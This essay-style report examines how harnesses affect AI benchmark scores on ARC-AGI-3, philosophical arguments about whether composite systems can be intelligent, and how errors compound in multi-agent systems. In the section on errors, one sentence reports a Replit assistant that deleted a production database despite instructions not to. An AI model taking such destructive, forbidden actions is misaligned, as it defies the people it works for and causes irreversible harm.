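OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the official test had its own harness problem, because the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, or about 42 boards at one character per cell.

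OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the private reasoning and the other, called compaction, to replace old history with a summary, as Codex does. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on these games, so Sol came fairly close to the average tester even though its harness contained no strategy for the games.

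OpenAI argues that the settings are general, since ChatGPT and Codex use them for everything, and that a test that switches them off measures something no customer buys. Defenders of harnesses often add that people use notes and tools too. That comparison supports OpenAI's two settings better than it supports harnesses that run code. The human testers remembered their plans from one move to the next, which the official harness prevented Sol from doing. But they had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so a system that writes a simulator of the game has help that they lacked.

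The argument about customers holds only if the benchmark resembles the customers' own work. A harness full of advice about grid games would raise the score on a benchmark of those games without helping a shop owner with a spreadsheet.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

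The Foundation now reports two results, one for each of two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all companies and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own context management, including hidden reasoning kept between requests. Neither harness gives the model a code interpreter by default.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to score very differently with the two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September that it scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Some press coverage ignored the difference between the harnesses. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that its launch report compared Astra's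 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness.

The table adds figures for the newest models, in per cent. Most of these come from the results the Foundation released on December 4, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
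| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Fable's score of 97.7 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists Provider Adapter scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, so it is probably a Provider Adapter score too. If so, Fable leads when every model has the same harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads when each has its own. The three models' scores span 31 points with the Standard harness but are within 3 points of one another when the models use their own context management.

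The Standard harness may partly measure how well a model writes notes. With this harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent with private reasoning set to low and 35.2 per cent with it switched off, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, the model scored 98.0 and 96.7 per cent at the same two settings.

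### Does the gain survive on unseen tasks?

A large gain from a harness can have two quite different causes. The designers may have put in knowledge of the task, or the harness may simply have stopped getting in the model's way. Testing the system on tasks that the designers never saw helps to separate them. With the same model and budget throughout, the share of the gain that survives is

(gain on unseen tasks) / (gain on tasks the designers knew)

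Suppose a harness raises a model's score from 10 to 90 per cent on known games, but only from 10 to 30 per cent on new ones. A quarter of the gain carries over to the new games, and the rest depended on knowing the original ones. For a fair comparison, the two sets should be about equally hard, and the model's starting scores should leave plenty of room to improve on both.

No published ARC-AGI-3 experiment supplies all four numbers, but the existing results can be sorted by what the designers could have known.

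| Harness and model | Games | Basic test | With harness | Could the designers study these games? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, Claude Opus 4.6 | TR87 variant | 0 | 97.1 | No |
| Duke, Claude Opus 4.6 | BP35 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public | 13.3 | 95.35 | Yes |
| OpenAI's two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public | 13.3 | 38.3 | Yes, but the settings already existed |
| Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra | 55 semi-private | 62.7 | 99.9 | No |

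Astra gained 37 points on games that OpenAI's engineers had not seen, from context management features that contain no advice about games. Little of that gain can be credited to anyone's knowledge of the puzzles, because the adapter preserved the model's own earlier reasoning. A harness can therefore account for much of a difference in scores even when its designers contribute almost nothing specific to the task.

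The best evidence on harnesses that have the model write code about the game comes from the Foundation's competition, which ranks entries on hidden games. The company Tufa Labs won the first interim prize in June with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize likens this approach to the Duke harness. Tufa Labs also won the final ranking in December, with 72.56 per cent. So a system built for this benchmark can do well on games its builders never saw.

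However, its builders knew to expect coloured grids, a handful of keys, several levels and a hidden goal, and they had 25 examples to practise on. The result rules out memorized solutions, but it doesn't show how much of the competence is specific to this kind of puzzle. Finding out would require testing the harness, unchanged, on a different kind of unfamiliar task, such as learning to operate new laboratory software.

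Another strong competition entry suggests how much people can supply even without seeing the test games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, which doesn't decide the final ranking. The system ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. Agents tried short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. No training used the test games, but one of the submissions used weights adapted by reinforcement learning, and Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together. Another open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 5.81 per cent in the Foundation's own testing in October. The models and conditions differ, so the 70-point gap doesn't measure the harness's effect. Still, people's engineering probably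 did much more for the competition entry than for a frontier model like Astra.

A harness that succeeds on new games can still contain human insight. People worked out the method in Schema's instruction to write down the rules, test them against the record and only then plan, and it would still be a human contribution if it worked everywhere. But this kind of knowledge prepares the system for new problems in general, as school does for a student, so it counts less against the system's generality than a stored solution does.

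The test also can't detect human preparation in the model's weights. The Foundation believes such preparation occurred with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, earlier benchmarks whose tasks are grids of coloured cells that models receive as numbers. While solving one task, Google's Gemini 3 correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colours. If a company trained a model on enough invented games resembling ARC-AGI-3, the model could do well on the hidden games even with the plainest harness, and part of the credit would again belong to the people who had prepared it for the test. The technical report's answer is to make the hidden games differ from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but can't rule it out.

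### When models write the tools

In many of the best ARC-AGI-3 systems, the model itself writes the most specialized parts. The Foundation ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, where the model could execute code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find paths. When it met the guards, it added a program with rules for combat, then one to predict how moving patrols would behave. It wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. In the Strands run, Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts for 25 games, about 29 per game.

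Nobody at Amazon or OpenAI had to know about the patrols in tu93. People supplied a log, an interpreter and a loop, and the system learned the game by playing it. If intelligence means the ability to learn, this is much better evidence of it than if people had written the patrol program into the harness. Such a program is still made for one game, though, and may be useless in the next.

Some systems revise the harness itself. Continual Harness, which Feng, Karten and colleagues submitted to the community leaderboard in June, has a component called the Refiner that uses the record of play to rewrite the agent's basic instructions, memory, skills and subagents. The system scored 20.5 per cent on the public games. An April entry called a-evolve automatically developed a controller with subagents and nine skills extracted from competition logs. It scored 12.3 per cent, at a cost of $5,300.

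Both did better than OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that scored 5.2 per cent in May after the Foundation adapted it to the games and gave it memory and code execution. Harnesses with a loop designed by people did much better. The Duke team's agent reached 50.2 per cent in March, and in July an entry called baseline1, in which the model builds and checks a Python simulation of each game, reached 99.0 per cent for $400. These entries didn't all use the same model, and models improved quickly between March and July, so the ranking is only a rough guide to which method is better. It does suggest that the most successful approach so far is for people to design the loop and the model to write everything specific to each game.

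Automatic design doesn't remove the problem of prior knowledge either. If a model extracts skills from logs of certain games and then plays the same games, its harness contains task-specific knowledge just as a handmade one would, even though no person wrote it down. The unseen-task test also applies when the model is the designer. Researchers could let a system revise its harness on the public games, freeze the result, and compare it with the original harness on hidden games, using the same model. If the revised harness still did better, the system would have found a better way of approaching new games, which is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence than a perfect score on games it had already practised. People would still deserve some credit for the revision procedure, since Feng, Karten and colleagues designed the Refiner, but they would have contributed much less about the games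 themselves.

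## Whether a whole can be intelligent or understand when its parts do not

Someone could accept every measurement of what the model, the tools and the designers contribute and still object that nothing in a composite system is intelligent, because the system is only a program that continues text, an interpreter that follows instructions and a loop of perhaps a hundred lines of code. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about similar objections decades before language models existed.

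### Dividing a mind into simpler workers

In the prologue to *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) asks how intelligence can come from things that have none. He answers that a mind consists of many small processes, each doing something that needs no thought, and that intelligence appears when they join "in certain very special ways". He calls these processes agents, but they are far simpler than today's AI agents.

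The idea grew partly out of a robot project in the 1960s. Minsky recalls in Edge's *Smart Machines* that each researcher at first tried to develop one method of machine vision. A method might look for an object's edges and piece them together, but some edges were hidden or faint, and others belonged to a decoration on the surface. The researchers then had to work out how to make several partial methods work together.

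Minsky also distinguishes an agent from an agency, which his *Glossary and Bibliography* defines as an assembly of parts considered by what it can accomplish as a unit. The book's example is Builder, which stacks toy blocks. Builder knows how to make a tower when considered as an agency that includes the agents it controls, but as a single agent it only switches those other agents on and off.

Many composite AI systems are poor examples of Minsky's idea that a mind can be made of mindless parts. According to *Examining the Society of Mind*, the agents in Minsky's societies are quite specialized, while people are general-purpose. A team of frontier models is closer to a human society, so its success is little evidence for Minsky's idea. AlphaGeometry is a better example because it combines a narrow model with a rule-following engine.

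The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related argument in 1978 and returned to it in *Competition in the brain* (2008). It addresses an old problem in explaining minds. If a person understands a sentence because something in the brain reads and understands it, then that inner reader's understanding needs an explanation too. Philosophers call the inner reader a homunculus (Latin for "little man"), and putting another one inside it starts an infinite regress.

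Dennett keeps the homunculi but makes each one less clever than the system it helps to explain. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English divides the job among subsystems that remember, evaluate and so on, then divides those into simpler ones, until each subsystem only has to pick the larger of two numbers. A machine can do that, so the explanation ends there.

The regress stops because each division yields parts that are less clever than the whole they make up. If the whole system is at level 10, its parts are at level 9 or below, and their parts are at level 8 or below. After ten divisions, no cleverness is left to explain. An inner reader as clever as the whole person would still be at level 10, so positing one would leave just as much cleverness to explain.

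Many composite AI systems fail this condition when first divided into parts. In the spreadsheet example, the model can do nearly everything the whole system can. Dividing the system into a model and a code interpreter explains how it got the arithmetic right, but not how it interpreted the owner's question. Explaining that requires dividing the model itself into simpler parts. The simplest are additions and multiplications, which are as mindless as Dennett's argument requires, but nobody has described all the levels between these operations and the whole of a frontier model. Dennett's argument therefore shows what form an explanation could take, but doesn't provide one.

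In 2008 Dennett still thought the argument was basically right, but he regretted describing the workers as a committee. He had come to believe that neurons compete for energy and influence, whereas a computer gives every circuit all the power it needs. He suspected that this difference is why many people feel a computer could never care about anything. A harness that assigns tasks and processing time is a committee in his sense. His revision matters more for whether a system could care about its goals than for whether it could reach them.

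Minsky's and Dennett's arguments apply most directly to the performance sense of intelligence, because both men describe each part by the job it does. They also meant to explain understanding, and most of the objections concern that attempt.

### Reasoning from the parts to the whole

Arguing that a system isn't intelligent because none of its parts is intelligent commits the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must have, or lack, whatever properties its parts have or lack. For example, a cat is alive even though none of its atoms are.

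Some properties are absent from a whole whenever they are absent from all its parts. If no part of a toy contains lead, the toy contains no lead, because the lead in the toy is the sum of the lead in its parts. Anyone who argues that a system cannot be intelligent because none of its parts are has to show that intelligence is like lead, and not like life, which a cell has although its molecules do not. If intelligence means performance, it is clearly not like lead, since AlphaGeometry solved problems that neither its symbolic engine nor its language model could solve alone. If it means learning, the comparison is also doubtful, because a system can gain a skill by saving working code while its existing programs and weights stay the same. Whether the comparison holds for understanding is disputed.

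Showing that this inference is a fallacy doesn't show that a composite system is intelligent. A heap of sand also has mindless parts, and it isn't intelligent. Minsky's claim depends on joining the parts in "very special ways", so the existence of an arrangement that works is no evidence that a particular harness uses it.

### The man in the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued that running the right program is never enough for understanding. His example in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) is software by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader can infer that he didn't eat it, and Schank's software could also answer questions that required this kind of inference.

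Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and he follows rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and sending other symbols back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes it doesn't understand either. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules about the form of symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean).

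The systems reply, given by researchers at Berkeley, holds that the man is only one component, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stores of symbols. On this view, it would be a fallacy of composition to conclude that the room understands nothing because the man doesn't.

Searle responds by imagining that the man memorizes the rules and symbols and does every calculation in his head. The whole system is then inside the man, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that the system can't understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him.

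This last step infers that a part lacks a property because the whole lacks it, which is no more reliable than inferring that a whole lacks a property because its parts do. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console. The laptop's processor can't execute the console's instructions directly, but the imitated console can, even though it is a process inside the laptop. Similarly, a man who doesn't understand Chinese could conceivably carry out a process that does.

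Searle considers a version of this objection in which the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He answers that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He says the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. That complaint is fair, but his description of what the Chinese subsystem knows equally assumes his own conclusion.

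A letter in The New York Review of Books objects that Searle makes the systems reply look silly by describing the system as a person plus "bits of paper". The reply's main point, according to the letter, is an ordinary distinction between levels. The papers would have to hold enough information about restaurants, people and language to deal with any question, and the man would contribute very little. This makes it less absurd to say that the system understands, but neither side has proved its case.

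In another reply discussed in Searle's paper, the computer controls a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causal links to the world. Searle responds by putting himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and learns nothing about what they mean. He would presumably treat a code interpreter the same way. When it returns "March, 8.4 per cent", the model receives more text. If text alone can't give a model any grasp of what a refund is, neither can text from a real file.

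A defender of the robot can answer that the text is about refunds because of its link to the file, whether or not any component has information about that link. Searle points out that a defender who says this has conceded to him that understanding depends on more than the program.

Searle also considers a robot whose computer simulates every synapse of a human brain and whose behaviour nobody could tell from a person's. He agrees that people would reasonably credit it with a mind, but only until they learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines of a kind, but he holds that a thinking machine must have causal powers equal to those of a brain. He compares the question of whether a machine has these powers to the question of whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll.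 But he doesn't say which powers these are, so his account provides no test for a new machine.

Searle's argument concerns only the understanding sense, because he assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect.

### A nation in place of a brain

In the Chinese room, one person does all the work, but Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, divides it among a billion people. He argues against functionalism, the view that a mental state such as pain is whatever state has the right causes and effects. If functionalism is correct, anything organized like a human mind has a mind, whatever it is made of.

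Block first imagines a human body with a group of tiny men in its head. A card on the wall shows the system's current state, and lights show signals from the sense organs. One man's only job is to wait until the card reads G and light 17 is on, then press button 191 and change the card to M. The others have equally simple jobs, and together the men reproduce the organization of one particular person. Block then replaces the tiny men with the people of China, who communicate by two-way radio, and replaces the card with a display on satellites. For an hour, the nation controls the body as that person's brain would.

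Block doubts that this system has any mental states, especially experiences. He admits that intuition is a poor guide, because a lump of grey tissue doesn't seem likely to have experiences either. But we know that we have both brains and experiences, and we have no such evidence about the nation. Its screams and winces don't help, since its organizers designed it to copy a person's. The same caution applies to language models. Developers train them on human writing, so a model may describe pain only because people do.

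According to *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987), Paul and Patricia Churchland challenged the example's numbers, arguing that it would take at least 10^30,000,000 people to represent the complexity of a mind. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so intuitions about it are weak evidence. This weakens Block's argument, but it gives no reason to think that the crowd would feel anything.

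Block argues that a whole can have a mind even when its parts have minds, so the minds of its people can't by themselves explain why the nation lacks one. He imagines tiny people who build spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. A traveller who eats food made from this matter gradually comes to consist of it, and Block thinks the traveller would go on thinking and feeling as before. Whether the whole has a mind seems to depend on how the parts' minds contribute to its working. By the same reasoning, a composite system that contains an intelligent model may or may not have a mind of its own.

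The nation argument is mainly about experience, which none of the three senses of intelligence mentions. It applies to the understanding sense if understanding requires experience. It does not affect the performance sense, because the nation does whatever the person would have done during that hour.

### A conversation from a stored list

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives another example, which challenges the idea that good enough behaviour proves intelligence. The number of different exchanges that two people could type in an hour is finite, because the keys and keystrokes are limited. In the example, a huge team of programmers picks out every exchange in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would answer, and stores them all in a machine.

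Block describes a machine that replies using stored conversations. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and sends back its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences and sends back the fourth sentence of one of them. It can respond sensibly to anything anyone types for an hour. Block writes that it nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows is that of its programmers.

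Nobody could build this machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. An hour's typing at 40 words a minute comes to 2,400 words. Even if only two words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 2^2400 possible conversations, or about 10^722, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block's argument requires only that the machine is possible in principle. But a system that runs on real hardware and can hold any conversation can't have stored all its replies, so it must work many of them out.

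Block rejects the objection that every machine's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. If people build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's although it came from the parents. In the stored-list machine, by contrast, a programmer thought of each joke. ARC Prize's program that replays human solutions to the ARC-AGI-3 games is a small working version of the stored list, unlike the programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote after meeting new guards in a maze.

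Block also describes a man called Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves into the game against the other. His play is no evidence that he is good at chess. A weak controller that passes hard questions to a stronger model, as the untrained Qwen3-8B did with GPT-5, deserves about as much credit for the answers as Jones does for his moves. But Jones and the two grandmasters together do play excellent chess, so the example counts only against crediting the relay with the skill, not against crediting the whole arrangement.

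Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. His claim rules out certain kinds of process, such as looking up stored replies, but leaves open which others would count as intelligent. Intelligent machines wouldn't have to work like people, and he would call Martians intelligent even if they made inferences by quite different methods.

On a strict reading of the performance sense, the stored-list machine is intelligent for up to an hour of typed conversation, which is a good reason to doubt that intelligence is only performance. Chollet's measure, which uses the learning sense, accounts for the knowledge a system started with. This machine started with an answer to everything, so it would show almost no acquired skill. The argument therefore favours the learning sense.

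### Notebooks, pencils and interpreters

Other philosophers have asked where a mind ends. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about a second, while turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players turn shapes on the screen both to find out whether they will fit and to move them into place. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process outside the head is part of thinking if it would count as part of thinking inside the head.

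Clark and Chalmers extend this principle to beliefs with the case of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up its address on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga does the same from memory. People would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. They think the same is true of Otto before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

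Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him and consults it regularly, can easily get at its contents, and trusts them automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary. The internet would usually fail to meet several of these conditions.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that processing can extend beyond the brain, as with a calculator one always carries, from the more contentious claim that beliefs like Otto's can. In a composite AI system, a code interpreter is like the calculator. Tong and colleagues had models either work through a program in text or let Python run it, which is much like choosing to rotate a Tetris shape in the head or on the screen. If the steps count as reasoning when the model writes them out, the principle implies that they also count when Python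 carries them out. A file of notes that the harness keeps between runs is more like Otto's notebook, particularly if the model wrote the notes and relies on them without checking.

Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* begins with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse extended-mind theorists of a coupling-constitution fallacy, which is concluding that a thing is part of a mind because it interacts closely with that mind. By comparison, nerves make muscles contract without being part of the muscles.

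Ablations can lead to the same mistake. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the outside component lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. But cutting the power would also reduce a composite system's score to zero, and nobody thinks the power supply does any of the reasoning. Clark and Chalmers's argument, however, is about the role a thing plays, and a power supply plays a very different role from a memory, so the joke about the pencil misses part of their case.

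Adams and Aizawa also argue that we need an account of what makes a process cognitive, and they propose two conditions. First, the process must involve non-derived content, meaning content that doesn't come from social convention. A thought about stopping has such content, unlike a stop sign, which means "stop" because people agreed that it should. Second, the process must follow the kinds of causal principles that psychologists find in brains.

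An interpreter seems to fail the test of content. A variable called "refund_total" is about refunds only because the model or a programmer uses it that way. It is much less clear whether the model passes. Its words get their public meanings from human convention, but Adams and Aizawa allow that a mind can represent conventional signs using states whose own meaning doesn't come from convention. Something similar might be true of the model's internal states.

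Part of Adams and Aizawa's evidence about causal principles is out of date. They list personal computers and mobile phones among the devices that can't process language or recognize faces in varied conditions as a brain can. Programs on such devices now do both. Brains and computers may still work on different principles, but these two abilities are no longer evidence that they do.

Another difficulty is deciding how closely to compare the roles. An interpreter and a person doing sums play the same role if it is described only as turning numbers into totals, but a more detailed description would separate them, because people forget digits and interpreters don't. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, argues that the appeal to equal roles leads either to "cognitive bloat", where far too many things count as part of the mind, or to a stalemate over the right level of detail.

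Engineers can avoid this dispute. Zhou and colleagues judge systems by their reliability. They cite Clark and Chalmers for the idea that intelligence is not located in the model alone, but decline to adopt the philosophers' stronger claims about what a mind is.

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their argument doesn't show that mindless parts can form a mind, because Otto already has a mind and the notebook adds to it. His case therefore gives no reason to think that a language model that understands nothing will start to understand when it gets an interpreter. If the model already understands something, the argument offers a reason to count the interpreter and the notes as part of what understands. In the performance sense, the argument supports crediting the model and its tools together.

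### Judgments that most members reject

A court or committee shows another way that a whole can have something its parts lack. In the usual example, which *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. By law, the defendant broke the contract if it forbade a certain action and the defendant took that action.

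| | Contract forbade the action | Defendant did it | Defendant broke the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion. It then rules that the defendant broke the contract, although two of the three judges think otherwise. With three premises, the court could even reach a verdict that every judge rejects, because if each judge rejects a different premise, every premise still passes by two votes to one.

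List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem extends beyond special cases. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it must work for any consistent opinions the members may have, give all members equal weight and treat all propositions alike.

The table shows why for three members and two premises, p and q. The statements "p", "q" and "not both p and q" each have two supporters. A rule that treats all members equally and all propositions equally can depend only on the number of supporters, so it must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them, because that commits the group to "not p", "not q" and "both p and q".

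A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up, such as treating premises and conclusions the same way. Its judgments then depend on its procedure as well as on its members' opinions. In a composite system, the harness can supply that procedure. Suppose three model calls vote on whether a spreadsheet column contains refunds and whether all its amounts are in the same currency, and the harness approves the total if each claim wins a majority. It may approve a total that two of the three calls would have rejected, so the system's judgment can differ from that of most of its members.

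Whether such a group is conscious is a separate question. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, treats corporations and AI systems as similar cases of non-human, goal-directed agents. But List (2016), in *What is it Like to be a Group Agent?*, argues tentatively that group agents lack conscious experience, even though their members have it. His argument relies on the integrated information theory of consciousness, so it depends on that theory being correct.

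The judges are intelligent, so the court doesn't show that intelligence can arise from parts that lack it. The voting result also doesn't depend on their intelligence, because three simple detectors reporting on the same two premises could produce the same table. The argument is relevant to the performance sense because it shows that a system's answers can be consistent, or wrong, in ways that a survey of its members would not reveal.

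## How errors arise and spread between components

Suppose a composite system has to complete 100 steps in a row, and each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If every step must be right and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance of a run without errors drops to one half after 69 steps. For a 99 per cent chance of completing all 100 steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.99 per cent of the time.

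This calculation assumes that nothing in the system ever catches a mistake. Now add a checker that accepts every right result and catches a share d of the wrong ones, after which the model tries the step again. If each attempt is right with probability p, the step ends with a right result with probability

p / (1 − (1 − p) · d)

If each step in a 100-step run independently has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, the whole run has a 37 per cent chance of being free of errors. Adding a checker that catches nine in ten errors raises that chance to 90 per cent, provided the errors it catches are corrected, while one that catches half raises it to about 60 per cent.

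The formula assumes that each new attempt is independent, which is often too optimistic. A model that misread an instruction will probably misread it again, and a checker built on the same model may misread it too. Errors can also make later errors more likely, because a wrong intermediate result stays in the prompt. But when a test fails at step 80, a coding agent can often go back and correct step 12. So a real system can do better or worse than 37 per cent. It does worst when a step can't be undone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

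### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, is useful when a verifier can pick out the right attempt. Someone who relies on a system's answers without checking them needs to know pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are right. If each attempt independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, pass@5 is 99.999 per cent and pass^5 is 59 per cent.

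Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. They used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. If an agent solves a task in a share p̂ of its runs, its consistency on that task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

The score is 1 if all runs end the same way and 0 if they split evenly. The table compares two imaginary agents that both succeed in 80 per cent of their runs.

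| | Always fails the same fifth of the tasks | Fails every task in one run out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at least once | 80% | 100% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 80% | 0% |
| Average consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The agent in the left column is much easier to use safely, because its owner can find out which tasks not to give it.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, lists average consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. Two runs of the same task, picked at random from the five, end differently about 8 per cent of the time at a score of 0.87 and about 28 per cent of the time at 0.55. The consistency scores in the study's preprint are too low because the original formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results.

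An agent can also score high on consistency by failing reliably. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7 per cent, had a consistency of 0.80. Consistency varies with the kind of task too. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall consistency, which also covers its actions and their cost, was 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved greatly over two years but reliability improved only slightly. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate the leading models of late 2026, so the gap may have changed since. They also used only one harness per benchmark and concede that others could give quite different results.

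Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and the team set it to zero wherever the model allowed. Results still varied, for reasons such as rounding differences and the load on the company's servers.

### Failures between components

In many failed runs, every component responded reasonably to its input. A tool result can be accurate and still mislead the model. Rabanser and colleagues describe a research assistant that receives an error from a temporarily unavailable search service. A good agent tries again or uses another service, but a brittle one may treat the error as proof that there are no results. The error message was accurate, and the model's conclusion would have been correct if the search had run and found nothing.

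Models handle obvious tool failures quite well. In one experiment, tools failed with a probability of 20 per cent, yet most agents kept nearly all their accuracy and the worst kept 81 per cent of it. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced accuracy more, with agents keeping between 76 and 96 per cent. This sensitivity matters when a lead model writes instructions for subagents, because it could word each instruction in many ways.

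A requirement can also disappear when the harness shortens a long history. The compression module that Hu and colleagues tested first moves very long tool outputs into files and leaves short previews in the prompt. If the history is still too long, it trims older messages while keeping recent results, and as a last resort a model writes a summary. If the shop owner mentions early on that orders from a certain wholesaler don't count as sales, and the summary leaves this out, the model will later include those orders in the total even though it follows its prompt exactly. Someone who read only the summary wouldn't notice the mistake, because nothing in it is false.

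Two agents can make different assumptions about the same data. One might record refunds as negative amounts, while the other expects positive amounts and subtracts them from sales. Subtracting a negative number increases the total, so the report counts refunds as extra income. Each agent's work would pass a test based on its own assumption, and only a test of the two together would expose the mistake.

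The fourth kind of failure comes from the stopping rule. A loop like Codex's ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. If the model writes that it will compare the monthly totals with the yearly total but doesn't include the tool call, the harness treats the message as the final answer and the check never happens.

### A taxonomy of multi-agent failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied how often such failures occur. They collected 1,642 traces (records of runs) from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. From 150 of these traces, experts identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Their agreement on the labels had a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then applied the categories to the larger collection.

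| Group | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), departing from the task description (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for missing information (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

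Loss of conversation history accounted for only 2.8 per cent of failures. Systems that work for hours and compress their history repeatedly might lose more. Agents stopped too early about half as often as they carried on because they didn't recognize that the work was finished.

In one of the study's examples, a login kept failing. The agent in charge of a phone app had information about the required username format but didn't pass it on to the supervising agent, which never asked for it. Neither agent could fix the problem alone, because the supervisor had the authority to change the username and the phone agent had the information needed to change it correctly.

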